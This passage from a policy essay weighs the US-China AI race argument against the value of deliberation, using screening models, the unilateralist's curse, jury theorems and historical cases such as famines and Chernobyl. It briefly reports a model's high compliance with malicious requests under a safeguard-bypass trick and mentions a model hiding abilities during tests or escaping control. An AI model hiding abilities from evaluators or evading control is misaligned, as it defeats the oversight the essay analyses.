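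Abiri's argument depends largely on whether one country's rules would reduce the danger enough. American law can stop an American company from releasing a model that helps people make a virus, but it can't recall a Chinese model that anyone may download. The argument is strongest where the dangerous system would be the country's own, and weaker where a rival with looser rules would soon release something similar.

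### A lead as time for safety

The best reply to Abiri is that regulation is needed, but only a country in the lead is in a position to regulate. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to pass rules for fear of falling behind. A country with a comfortable lead could stop to test. Aschenbrenner made a similar point in 2024, when he wanted a lead large enough to give up some of it for safety at the most dangerous moment.

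Anthropic adds that whoever leads should be careful, and presents evidence that Chinese developers have been less careful. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. The US government's testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which lets users remove any safeguards.

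Abiri criticizes a government that wants to win first and regulate afterwards. Amodei wants both the lead and a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, so the criticism doesn't describe his position. Anthropic's argument also holds if the lead is temporary. A lead of a few months would be worth having if developers used the time to find a flaw that would otherwise have killed people.

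A lead then improves safety only if leaders actually use it instead of always saving it for later. Trump's refusal in May to sign the order for 90-day tests is discouraging, because he gave the lead over China as his reason and the tests would have used only part of it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

### The effects of race rhetoric

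In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race is under way. They argue that such talk discourages the slow, cooperative work of deciding how to use AI well, and that it may start a race. In a real race, developers would be tempted to skimp on safety and governments might come into conflict. Even winning would be risky, because it could concentrate enormous power in the winner's hands. They recommend describing AI as a priority that countries can pursue together.

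The paper is an argument and does not measure how much this language changes policy, but companies have certainly found it useful. Abiri recalls that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. That claim had nothing to do with frontier AI, and companies can use similar claims about China to oppose almost any rule.

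In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was making an all-out effort to build superintelligence. Its policies were mostly about using AI in the economy and becoming self-sufficient in chips. He thought that American claims of an all-out Chinese effort might provoke one.

Chinese leaders do use competitive language. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips and basic software. But a government can want the best chips without believing that the leader in AI would gain a decisive advantage. Some Chinese companies go further than their government. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion was reasonable when he published it, but it needs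 checking again as Chinese models improve and American officials keep saying there is a race.

President Trump has repeatedly described the AI competition as a race. In July 2026 he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", and that safeguards should do "as little as possible". IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) also quotes his claim that America "would be in last place" without his policy of letting companies build their own power plants.

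On 13 September, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, reporters at Trump's Irish golf course asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. According to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he said the United States was leading and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said the things they warned of would not happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson largely agreed but allowed for "some guardrails". Trump did not explain what a country wins when it wins AI, so his remark could refer to a decisive weapon or a large share of the software market.

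Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded the next day that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a Global Times editorial had already called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The commerce ministry dismissed American complaints about distillation and accused Washington of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

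Chinese officials were reacting to the fact that Amodei's slowdown proposal sought Beijing's cooperation on safety while also seeking to keep it from buying the best chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like on those terms. But China's minister of state security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks, so Beijing's objection to the proposal doesn't show that it thinks the dangers are imaginary.

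### Six beliefs about Chinese advantages

Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to explain why the measured American lead reassures so few people in Washington. She finds six beliefs that let someone accept that Chinese models are behind and still fear that China is winning. Three concern AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its outputs (commercial success, the popularity of China's open-weight models, and diffusion).

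The belief that Chinese AI researchers are returning home relies on famous cases such as Yang Zhilin, who returned from the United States and now runs Moonshot. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. China may train more top researchers than any other country, but the United States employs many of them.

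China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, though industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that it can't make up for the shortage of advanced chips and memory, so a slowdown in America would not suddenly let China turn spare electricity into better models.

Chinese and American laboratories begin with much the same, mostly Western, text, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and the big Chinese platforms keep outsiders from collecting what their users write. This weakens the belief that China's surveillance system and huge population of internet users give it an advantage in data. Laboratories now gain more from specialised training data, and the Chinese industry that produces it is young.

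The three beliefs about results lead to a different worry. If China is better at selling and using AI, the frontier may be America's only advantage, and slowing down would give up that advantage. This is the most persuasive part of what Qian calls the "but China" bundle because it fits Ding's view that use matters more than invention, but that view also makes it a poor argument for hurrying. If the contest depends on how well factories and hospitals use AI, a few more months at the frontier will not make up for American firms using it badly, and the remedy would be to help them use it better.

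Qian traces the anxiety to three mistakes. Americans treat Chinese plans as achievements, treat resources as capabilities, and treat a few striking examples as typical of the whole country. She thinks fear of losing then leads people to notice whatever confirms it. Unless someone addresses the fear, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any slowdown.

Some of this fear may be more reasonable than she allows. Someone who believes in the decisive prize has reason to prefer a 12-month lead to a seven-month one, and a 24-month lead to either. They can want a larger lead and still give up part of it for safety. But the people Qian questioned in Washington had no sufficient lead in mind, so no measurement could show them that they had reached it.

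### The missile gap

American politicians have worried before about falling behind when the United States was ahead. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. Over the next three years, many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

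| Date | Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | US intelligence forecast | 100 in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| September 1961 | US intelligence estimate | 10 to 25 launchers |
| 1961 | Number in service, as historians now count them | 4 |

By late 1961 the United States had several dozen such missiles, as well as submarines carrying nuclear missiles and far more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union, so the gap was in America's favour.

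The 1958 forecast described what Soviet industry could build, but people read it as a prediction of what the Soviet Union would build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Qian describes a similar mistake, that of treating a rival's resources and ambitions as achievements.

The correction came too late to prevent an expensive response. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, but the White House quickly disowned the remark. The United States later deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, and that each side's preparations had driven the other's.

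American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years before the date the CIA thought most likely. Officials can cite that surprise as a reason to worry that China is closer than it looks, or cite the missile estimates as a reason to think the worry exaggerated. Photographs from the first spy satellites helped to settle the argument about missiles in 1960 and 1961. Officials today have better evidence than their predecessors had in 1958, because anyone can test a Chinese model on the day of its release, but this doesn't help with models that companies have not released.

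## How extra scrutiny stops bad decisions, and what it costs

Premise 4 is a comparison between the harm of losing a lead and the harm of the mistakes that deliberation would have prevented. Analysts can test a Chinese model and estimate how far behind it is, but nobody can count the mistakes a country avoided. Economists and philosophers instead assume that everyone who reviews a decision is sometimes wrong, and work out when adding another reviewer helps.

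### Two approvals or one

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, treat an organisation as fallible people who accept or reject projects. They compare a hierarchy, where a project needs approval from every level, with a polyarchy, where approval from any one person is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

In this model, "hierarchy" means that many people have to consent, so it resembles deliberative government. The word is misleading because it suggests a leader giving orders, whereas a leader who decides alone is a single screener in the model.

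Suppose each screener approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, screeners judge independently, and one project in ten is bad.

| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 80% | 30% |
| Two screeners, both must approve | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| Two screeners, either may approve | 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% | 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% |

Let a good project bring a gain of 1 and a bad one a loss of *K*. The average value per project is then:

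- one screener: 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.3*K* = 0.72 − 0.03*K*
- both must approve: 0.9 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.09*K* = 0.576 − 0.009*K*
- either may approve: 0.9 × 0.96 − 0.1 × 0.51*K* = 0.864 − 0.051*K*

Compared with using a single screener, requiring both screeners to approve loses 0.144 in good projects and avoids 0.021*K* in harm, so it is better once *K* exceeds 0.144 ÷ 0.021, or about 6.9. Below that, letting either screener approve works best.

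Suppose the second review also causes a delay that loses 0.1 per project. Requiring both reviews then gives up 0.244, and the threshold rises to 0.244 ÷ 0.021, or about 11.6. The harm from a bad project would have to be almost 12 times the benefit of a good one to justify the second review. When Hegseth says that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, he is in effect claiming that the ratio for military AI is below such a threshold.

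Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, note that the order of reviews affects how long a decision takes. A hierarchy takes the longest because each level waits for the one below, whereas committee members can all review a project at once. They add that delay can reduce a project's value because of what competitors do in the meantime, as in patent races.

For a catastrophic mistake, *K* might be in the thousands, which in the model justifies many more approvals. With the same screeners and no harm from delay, a third approval is worth requiring once *K* passes about 18, and a fourth once it passes about 49. At a *K* of 1,000, the best number is seven, which would stop all but about two in 10,000 bad projects but also 79% of the good ones. A country that treated every AI decision as a possible catastrophe would lose most of the benefits of AI, so it matters a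 great deal whether officials can identify the few decisions that need this much scrutiny.

A government can also add reviewers without requiring them all to agree. If two approvals out of three are enough, the same screeners pass about 90% of good projects and 22% of bad ones, which is better than a single screener on both counts. If the third reviewer costs nothing, this rule also beats requiring two out of two until *K* reaches about 18. Sah and Stiglitz find that the best number of approvals to require rises as the proposed projects get worse.

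Better reviewers may help more than additional ones. A single screener who approved 90% of good projects and only 10% of bad ones would outperform our two ordinary screeners until *K* reached 234. This is the strongest argument for directive government, since a brilliant leader with good advisers might do better than a mediocre parliament. But a country can't count on having such a leader. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) study organisations whose managers choose their successors. They find that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised, because a leader's own quality then affects appointments throughout the system.

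### Who screens the models

The House, the Senate and the president screen bills rather than AI models. If each independently approved 80% of good safety laws, only 51% of those laws would get through all three, so requiring more approvals would reduce protection.

Model release looks much more like a polyarchy. Any one of several laboratories can release a model with some dangerous ability, and one release is enough to make that ability available. More veto points in Congress would not change this as long as no law requires approval before release.

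With the same figures as before, suppose five laboratories each consider a release that would in fact be harmful. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If each laboratory needed two independent approvals internally, the chance would fall to 38%, and a beneficial release would still happen 99% of the time. Internal vetoes cost society very little here because another laboratory will usually release what one of them wrongly holds back. (The laboratory that holds back may lose a lot of money, which is one reason not to expect it to set up a strong veto voluntarily.)

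If every such release needed approval from a regulator as reliable as the other screeners, the 83% could fall to 25%. The regulator would also block a fifth of the beneficial releases, and no competitor could make up for its mistakes.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the problem doesn't depend on greed or recklessness. They imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take a step that affects the whole group. Each person estimates the step's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic estimate therefore determines whether the step is taken, and the larger the group, the further that estimate is likely to be above the truth.

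The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less than the winner paid.

In the formal model, a step has a true value *V*, and each of *N* agents sees *V* plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that somebody acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. If a harmful step has a value of −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one agent acting alone would take it about 16% of the time. With four equally careful agents, somebody takes it about half the time, and with ten, 82% of the time.

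Bostrom and colleagues propose that when any one of several agents could take a step alone, each should be less willing to do so. The agents could share their evidence, though discussion may be impractical or fail to settle their disagreement. Each could also demand a better case before acting. If the possible steps are on average neither good nor bad, and their values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, each of two agents should act only when its own estimate of a step's value is above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. A laboratory that thinks a release would be mildly beneficial should therefore ask why no other laboratory has done it.

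The simplest remedy is to let the group decide, for example by majority vote. A member who still disagrees can follow the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Countries often make such group decisions through national laws, but the curse remains when several countries can each allow the same thing. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the country with the most favourable view of it is the most likely to permit it.

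The curse also applies to vetoes. When any member of a group can block a plan, the most pessimistic member decides, and the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If a law has a true value of +1 and three bodies can each block it, at least one will do so about 40% of the time, even if all three are trying to serve the public interest. Bostrom and colleagues give the permanent members' veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example, though they acknowledge that some of those vetoes just reflect national interests.

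Bostrom and colleagues also concede that following their principle in the past might not have made the world better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, when most people with his access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the successes of people who acted alone may simply be more memorable, and that people used to be too deferential for other reasons, so some excess boldness helped to correct for this. The forum essay's objection is more convincing for leaks and new ideas than for models that could help someone make a virus, because a society can survive many bad ideas while it waits for a good one but may not survive even one engineered pandemic.

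### What a majority knows

So far, adding people has reduced one kind of mistake but increased another. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a majority vote can reduce both. Suppose a question has a right answer, each voter is more likely than not to find it, and the voters' errors are independent. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty, because individual mistakes increasingly cancel out.

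The weak point of group review is the assumption that members err independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people can err together even if they never speak to one another, because they rely on the same evidence or way of thinking. The table compares two groups whose members are each right 60% of the time. In the first, their errors are independent. In the second, all members see the same evidence, which is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the other 20%. Each member has a 70% chance of being right when the evidence is sound, but only a 20% chance when it is misleading.

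| Number of voters | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

The encyclopedia notes that a group can't do better than its evidence allows. When voters share the same evidence, the majority is right at most about 80% of the time, however many people vote. When that evidence is misleading, a large group does worse than one person, who still has a one-in-five chance of being right by luck.

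The reviewers of a frontier model could easily all rely on the same evidence. If the company's own tests are the only evidence, its safety board, a regulator and a congressional committee will all read the same results. A model that hides an ability during those tests could mislead all three. An outside laboratory that ran different tests would add more protection than another committee reading the company's report.

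Condorcet's theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a model gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon is such a question. How much risk a country should accept for faster medical research is partly a question of value, and some philosophers deny that questions of value have correct answers. Voting can still be a fair way to settle them, but Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to expect the majority to be right.

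The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that deliberation before a vote usually helps, even though it makes people's judgments more alike and so might seem to destroy the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem assumes. On its account, deliberation helps because people who pool their evidence each end up with more of it. The benefit depends on how different the people were to begin with, so ten officials trained in the same ministry would gain little from deliberating.

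### Landemore's case for including many people

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues that inclusive deliberation produces good decisions. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, she contends that a group's intelligence depends more on its members' cognitive diversity, or differences in how they think about problems, than on their individual ability. In *Democratic Reason*, a working paper with the same title as her 2013 book, she adds that if including more people increases this diversity, "more is bound to be smarter", other things being equal. She sets aside, among other things, the time and effort that communication takes, which matter a great deal when the concern is delay.

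Her argument relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In simulations they published in 2004, computer programs searched for the highest of 2,000 numbers arranged in a circle. Each program checked the numbers a few fixed distances ahead and moved whenever it found a higher one. When it got stuck, another program in its group took over from that spot. Groups of randomly chosen programs did slightly better than groups of the best individual programs, because the best ones used similar steps and got stuck in the same places.

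Hong and Page also proved the "diversity trumps ability" theorem. It assumes, roughly, that no single problem-solver always finds the best answer, but that for any answer short of the best, at least one member of the group can improve on it. A group chosen at random from a large enough pool of competent people will then almost certainly outperform a group of the best individuals.

Weymark (2015), in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*, thinks that popular statements of the theorem are inaccurate and have misled some critics, but he also finds that it doesn't fit decisions between two options. The theorem assumes that someone in the group can improve on any answer but the best, and that no single member always finds the best. With two options, a member who can move from the worse to the better would also stay with the better if they started there, and so would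 always find it. The assumptions therefore can't both hold for a plain choice between approving a model and refusing it.

Abigail Thompson, a mathematician, argued in 2014 that the theorem is trivial once its errors are corrected. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (Ancell, 2016) disputes that these results support Landemore's conclusion that democracy is "likely to be a better decision procedure than any non-democratic decision procedures". The programs in the simulation all searched for the highest number and could identify it when they found it. Legislators often want different things and may not agree that a proposal is an improvement, even after hearing a good case for it.

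Even if Landemore's critics are right, a more modest claim is still useful, that diversity is likely to help most while people are designing the rules and looking for hazards. Writing a safety test is an open-ended search for dangers, and a nurse, a chemist and a hacker may each think of one the others missed. Once someone points it out, the rest can often see that it is real. Diversity gives less reason to require all of them to approve each model afterwards.

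### The value of waiting

A review can be worth the delay even if the reviewers are no wiser than the person who wants to act, because new information may arrive while they deliberate. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision can't be undone, the chance to learn more before making it has a value of its own. A person who only compares average gains and losses will overlook this value and act too early.

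Suppose a company can release a model now or in six months. Releasing it now has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 1 and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 5. That is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so releasing now looks worthwhile. Suppose also that waiting reduces the gain by a fifth, but that tests will show by then whether the model is dangerous. The company would release it only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average.

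Waiting can be better than immediate release even if the tests are imperfect. If they caught only half the dangerous models and never rejected a safe one, waiting would be worth 0.72 − 0.25 = 0.47, compared with 0.4 for immediate release. But if committees spent the six months arguing about jurisdiction and learned nothing about the model, waiting would be worth only 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22.

The answer also depends on whether the release can be reversed. If the company could withdraw a dangerous model early enough to limit the loss to 0.5, releasing now would be worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, and waiting would be a mistake. This is a reason to treat publishing a model's weights differently from running the model on the company's own computers. The company can switch off a model it runs itself, although some harm may already have happened, but it can't get published weights back. It therefore has much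 more to gain from another few months of testing before it publishes weights.

The argument also assumes that delaying a release delays the harm. If a competitor is about to publish an equally dangerous model, a company that waits gives up revenue and prevents little harm, beyond giving people time to prepare defences. Waiting is most valuable when a decision covers everyone who could take the same step, or when the leader is far enough ahead that nobody else can take it yet. A lead and a period of scrutiny can therefore support each other, as Anthropic argues.

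### When more scrutiny doesn't help

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, observe that enough fallible reviewers, suitably arranged, could in principle make perfect decisions if their judgments are better than random, and that only the cost prevents this. Another obstacle in real institutions is that reviewers copy one another. An official who knows that a respected agency has already approved a model may not examine it closely. In the two-screener example, suppose that half the time the second screener copies the first. The second review then prevents half as much harm and loses half as many good projects, but causes the same delay, so the threshold rises from 11.6 to about 16.4. If the second screener always copies the first, the second review only adds delay.

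Reviewers may also become careless when there are many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members of large bodies can feel less responsible and make less effort. When approval has to be unanimous, even a conscientious reviewer may reason that her vote matters only if everyone else approves, and that if they all approve, her doubts must be mistaken. If they all think this way, seven reviewers can approve a project without any of them acting on their doubts.

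Interest groups can take advantage of veto points. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that serves their own interests. An industry that wants to block a safety law needs to win over only one of the bodies that can stop it. If seven bodies each had an independent 10% chance of being won over, the chance of at least one being won over would be 52%. An established company could also use an approval process to hold back its competitors, which is what Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking in 2025. Judging how well veto points protect a country therefore requires knowing who influences them, as well as how many there are.

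Discussion can also make a group more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups of residents from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Most of the Boulder groups became more liberal, and most of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Members of each group also disagreed less with one another afterwards. The participants had talked only to people from their own city, so they mostly heard new arguments for what they already believed. A safety committee of only worried researchers could become more extreme in the same way, as could a military committee whose members all feared losing to China.

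The most serious difficulty arises when refusing a project could lead to catastrophe. In the worked example, turning down a good project meant losing a gain of only 1. If that project would have prevented a disaster and was worth 10, the threshold for requiring both approvals would rise from 6.9 to about 69. An order to disconnect a model that has escaped its developer's control is such a project. It would make sense to let any one of several officials give that order, because a mistaken shutdown is usually easy to reverse, but to require several approvals for a release that nobody could undo.

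A single test lasting a few months would use up only part of the American lead, so it seems exaggerated to call the delay itself the catastrophic choice, as someone who expects China to gain a decisive strategic advantage would. But suppose that refusing a good project did as much harm as approving a bad one. Requiring approval from both of the same two screeners would then be better than relying on one only if more than about 43% of the projects were bad, even with a second review that took no time.

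## Whether deliberative states make fewer catastrophic mistakes

In the screening models, extra reviewers prevent mistakes if they judge independently and can refuse. Economists and political scientists have looked for a similar effect in history by comparing how often different kinds of government fail badly. Nearly all of them sort countries into democracies and autocracies, because the available data cover how rulers gain office but seldom how many bodies had to agree to a decision. Their findings are therefore indirect evidence about deliberation.

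### Famine

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. He argued that a free press reports hunger early, and that a government facing elections has a strong reason to respond. Responding is also fairly cheap, since a famine usually threatens a small part of the population, and the state can give those people jobs or money to buy food. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed two to three million people. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. When drought ruined harvests in Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the state employed about five million people on public works.

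The claim that functioning democracies do not have famines depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 had elected governments and hunger severe enough that some observers called it famine. During the 1943 famine, Bengal belonged to an empire with a parliament and a free press in London, but the people who starved could not vote for that parliament.

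Sen also stressed that democracies tolerate hunger that kills slowly. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared India's ordinary death rate with China's, which was much lower. They estimated that the difference amounted to nearly four million extra deaths a year in India, so that every eight years more people died this way than had died in China's great famine. Journalists and opposition parties can make a scandal of a famine more easily than of chronic malnutrition, which is seldom news.

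China's famine of 1959–1961 is the deadliest on record. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, cite estimates of between 16.5 and 45 million deaths. Grain production per person fell by about 15% in 1959, a serious drop that did not have to be fatal. They calculate that the countryside still had about 2,330 calories per person per day after the state took its share. People needed about 800 to stay alive and 1,870 for heavy labour and healthy child development. Since the average was high enough, some places must have had far less than others.

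Death rates were higher in regions that normally grew more food per person, which happened only in the famine years. Meng and colleagues explain this by the way the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota in advance from past harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not easily change the quota when a harvest failed. These invented figures, in kilograms per person, show how that could leave the richer region with less:

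| | Richer region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 300 |
| Quota, set to leave 250 | 150 | 50 |
| Actual harvest, 15% lower | 340 | 255 |
| Grain left | 190 | 205 |

Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the deaths. Officials had exaggerated harvests, so the economists reconstructed production from weather, soil and other data that nobody had a reason to falsify. They also checked death rates against the number of survivors from each birth year in the 1990 census. Their estimate allows for other causes, including the zeal of provincial leaders, to which another study attributes about 16% of the deaths.

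They trace the rigid quotas to poor communications and political tension, which kept the central government from responding quickly to a bad harvest. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the government's farm and industrial policies in a private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against officials who shared his doubts. The state then took a share of the harvest about 28% higher than the year before. It did not begin to respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the deaths had occurred.

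A legislature or a newspaper that could safely report empty granaries might have saved millions of people. But China's directive government did correct itself once its leaders accepted the facts. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began importing more grain than it exported. It took much smaller shares of later harvests, and China has not had a famine since.

### Leaders and growth

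Admirers of directive government usually point to economic growth rather than famine. ProMarket (2018) quotes the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote of China that one party "can just impose the politically difficult but critically important policies" a society needs if its leaders are reasonably enlightened.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) found that this proviso matters a great deal. Simply comparing growth under different leaders would mislead, because recessions help to remove leaders from office. The paper therefore used 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000, when the timing had nothing to do with the economy. For each leader, it compared growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after, and tested whether the change was unusual for that country.

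Economic growth changed by unusually large amounts after autocrats died. Jones and Olken estimate that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. They detected no effect for democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effect was stronger where no party or legislature limited the leader. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards.

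Across all 57 deaths, growth was about as likely to rise as to fall, and the average change was almost zero, so replacing an autocrat can go well or badly. An autocrat two standard deviations worse than average would lower growth by 4.2 percentage points a year, leaving income about a third lower after ten years than under an average autocrat. If the quality of autocrats follows a normal distribution, about one in 44 is at least that bad. Equally good leaders are just as likely, but they don't make up for the bad ones if the main aim is to avoid disasters.

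The study's main weakness is that it covers few deaths. Only 22 of the leaders were democrats, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in wars and civil conflicts after leaders died and found nothing unusual, but they warn that these events may be too rare for their method to detect an effect.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) finds that a country that becomes a democracy ends up about 20% richer per person than it would have been otherwise. The estimate accounts for lasting differences between countries and for the recessions that often bring dictators down. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years, and that the full 20% takes about 25 years. That is 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is worthwhile but too slow to help a country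 that fears losing a seven-month lead.

### Reporting bad news

Economists who compare governments also depend on statistics that those governments publish. In a 2022 paper summarised by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, Luis Martínez tested whether autocracies exaggerate their growth figures, using satellite measurements of night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Light tends to increase with economic activity and is hard for officials to falsify. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported higher growth than democracies. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

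Economic structure can affect the comparison, since a factory and a bank with the same output produce different amounts of light, but Martínez found that differences in structure and development did not explain the gap. He also found more exaggeration where a government had more to gain from it or faced fewer checks. If he is right that autocracies exaggerate their official figures, studies that use those figures probably understate how much better democracies do.

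A leader who punishes bad news will receive false reports and be misled along with outsiders. The Becker Friedman Institute mentions an extreme case from 1937, when the Soviet state executed the civil servants in charge of a census that gave unsatisfactory results.

The Chernobyl accident shows that such habits can lead to disaster in an industry with dangerous technology. On 26 April 1986, operators at the nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test while the reactor was unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a design flaw made the power surge before it could fall, and the reactor exploded. Engineers had seen the flaw at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the designers knew about it, but the Chernobyl operators' instructions did not adequately warn of it.

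Managers and officials were then slow to pass on bad news. Most of the staff's instruments could not measure the true radiation level, and managers reported the highest reading on the dial as though it were the actual figure. By most accounts, the plant's director dismissed a much higher measurement from his own civil-defence chief. Officials did not evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat, which had almost 50,000 residents, until about 36 hours after the explosion. Moscow told the public about the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radioactive dust that morning. The May Day parade in Kyiv went ahead three days later.

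American companies had also failed to pass on a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged the company to warn other plants. It had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake and part of the core melted.

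The two countries differed more in their safeguards and investigations than in the mistakes themselves. American regulators required a strong containment building, which kept most of the radioactive material inside at Three Mile Island, whereas the Chernobyl reactor had no full containment. A presidential commission published a critical report on the American accident within seven months. The Soviet account to foreign experts in August 1986 put most of the blame on the operators, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers did not fully acknowledge the role of the reactor's design until 1992. Independent scrutiny did not prevent the American accident, but it made the consequences less severe and helped other plants learn from the accident quickly.

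### Choosing wars

Historians can also compare governments by counting which ones win their wars. Reiter and Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002) finds that democracies win about 80% of the wars they fight. Its main explanation is that democracies choose their wars better. An elected leader who starts a losing war is likely to lose office, so leaders start only wars they are confident of winning. Free debate and officers who can speak frankly also give them a better idea of their chances.

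Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, counts the wars again and gets similar totals. Democracies won 23 of the 28 wars they fought to a result between 1815 and 1991, and the more democratic side won 36 of 51. But he finds at least six problems with the data. For example, the Second World War counts as one democratic victory, although Germany defeated several democracies in 1940 and the Soviet Union did much of the later fighting. In other wars, the democracy was so much stronger that its form of government hardly mattered. Desch cites another study in which the stronger side won about 71% of wars, the same share as the more democratic side in his count.

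Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, objects to leaving draws out of the analysis of war outcomes. Once he includes them, democracies' statistical advantage disappears. He also examines President Johnson's decision to escalate the war in Vietnam. Officials expected a long and costly stalemate, but Johnson feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic programme. In that case, having to answer to voters made a bad war more likely.

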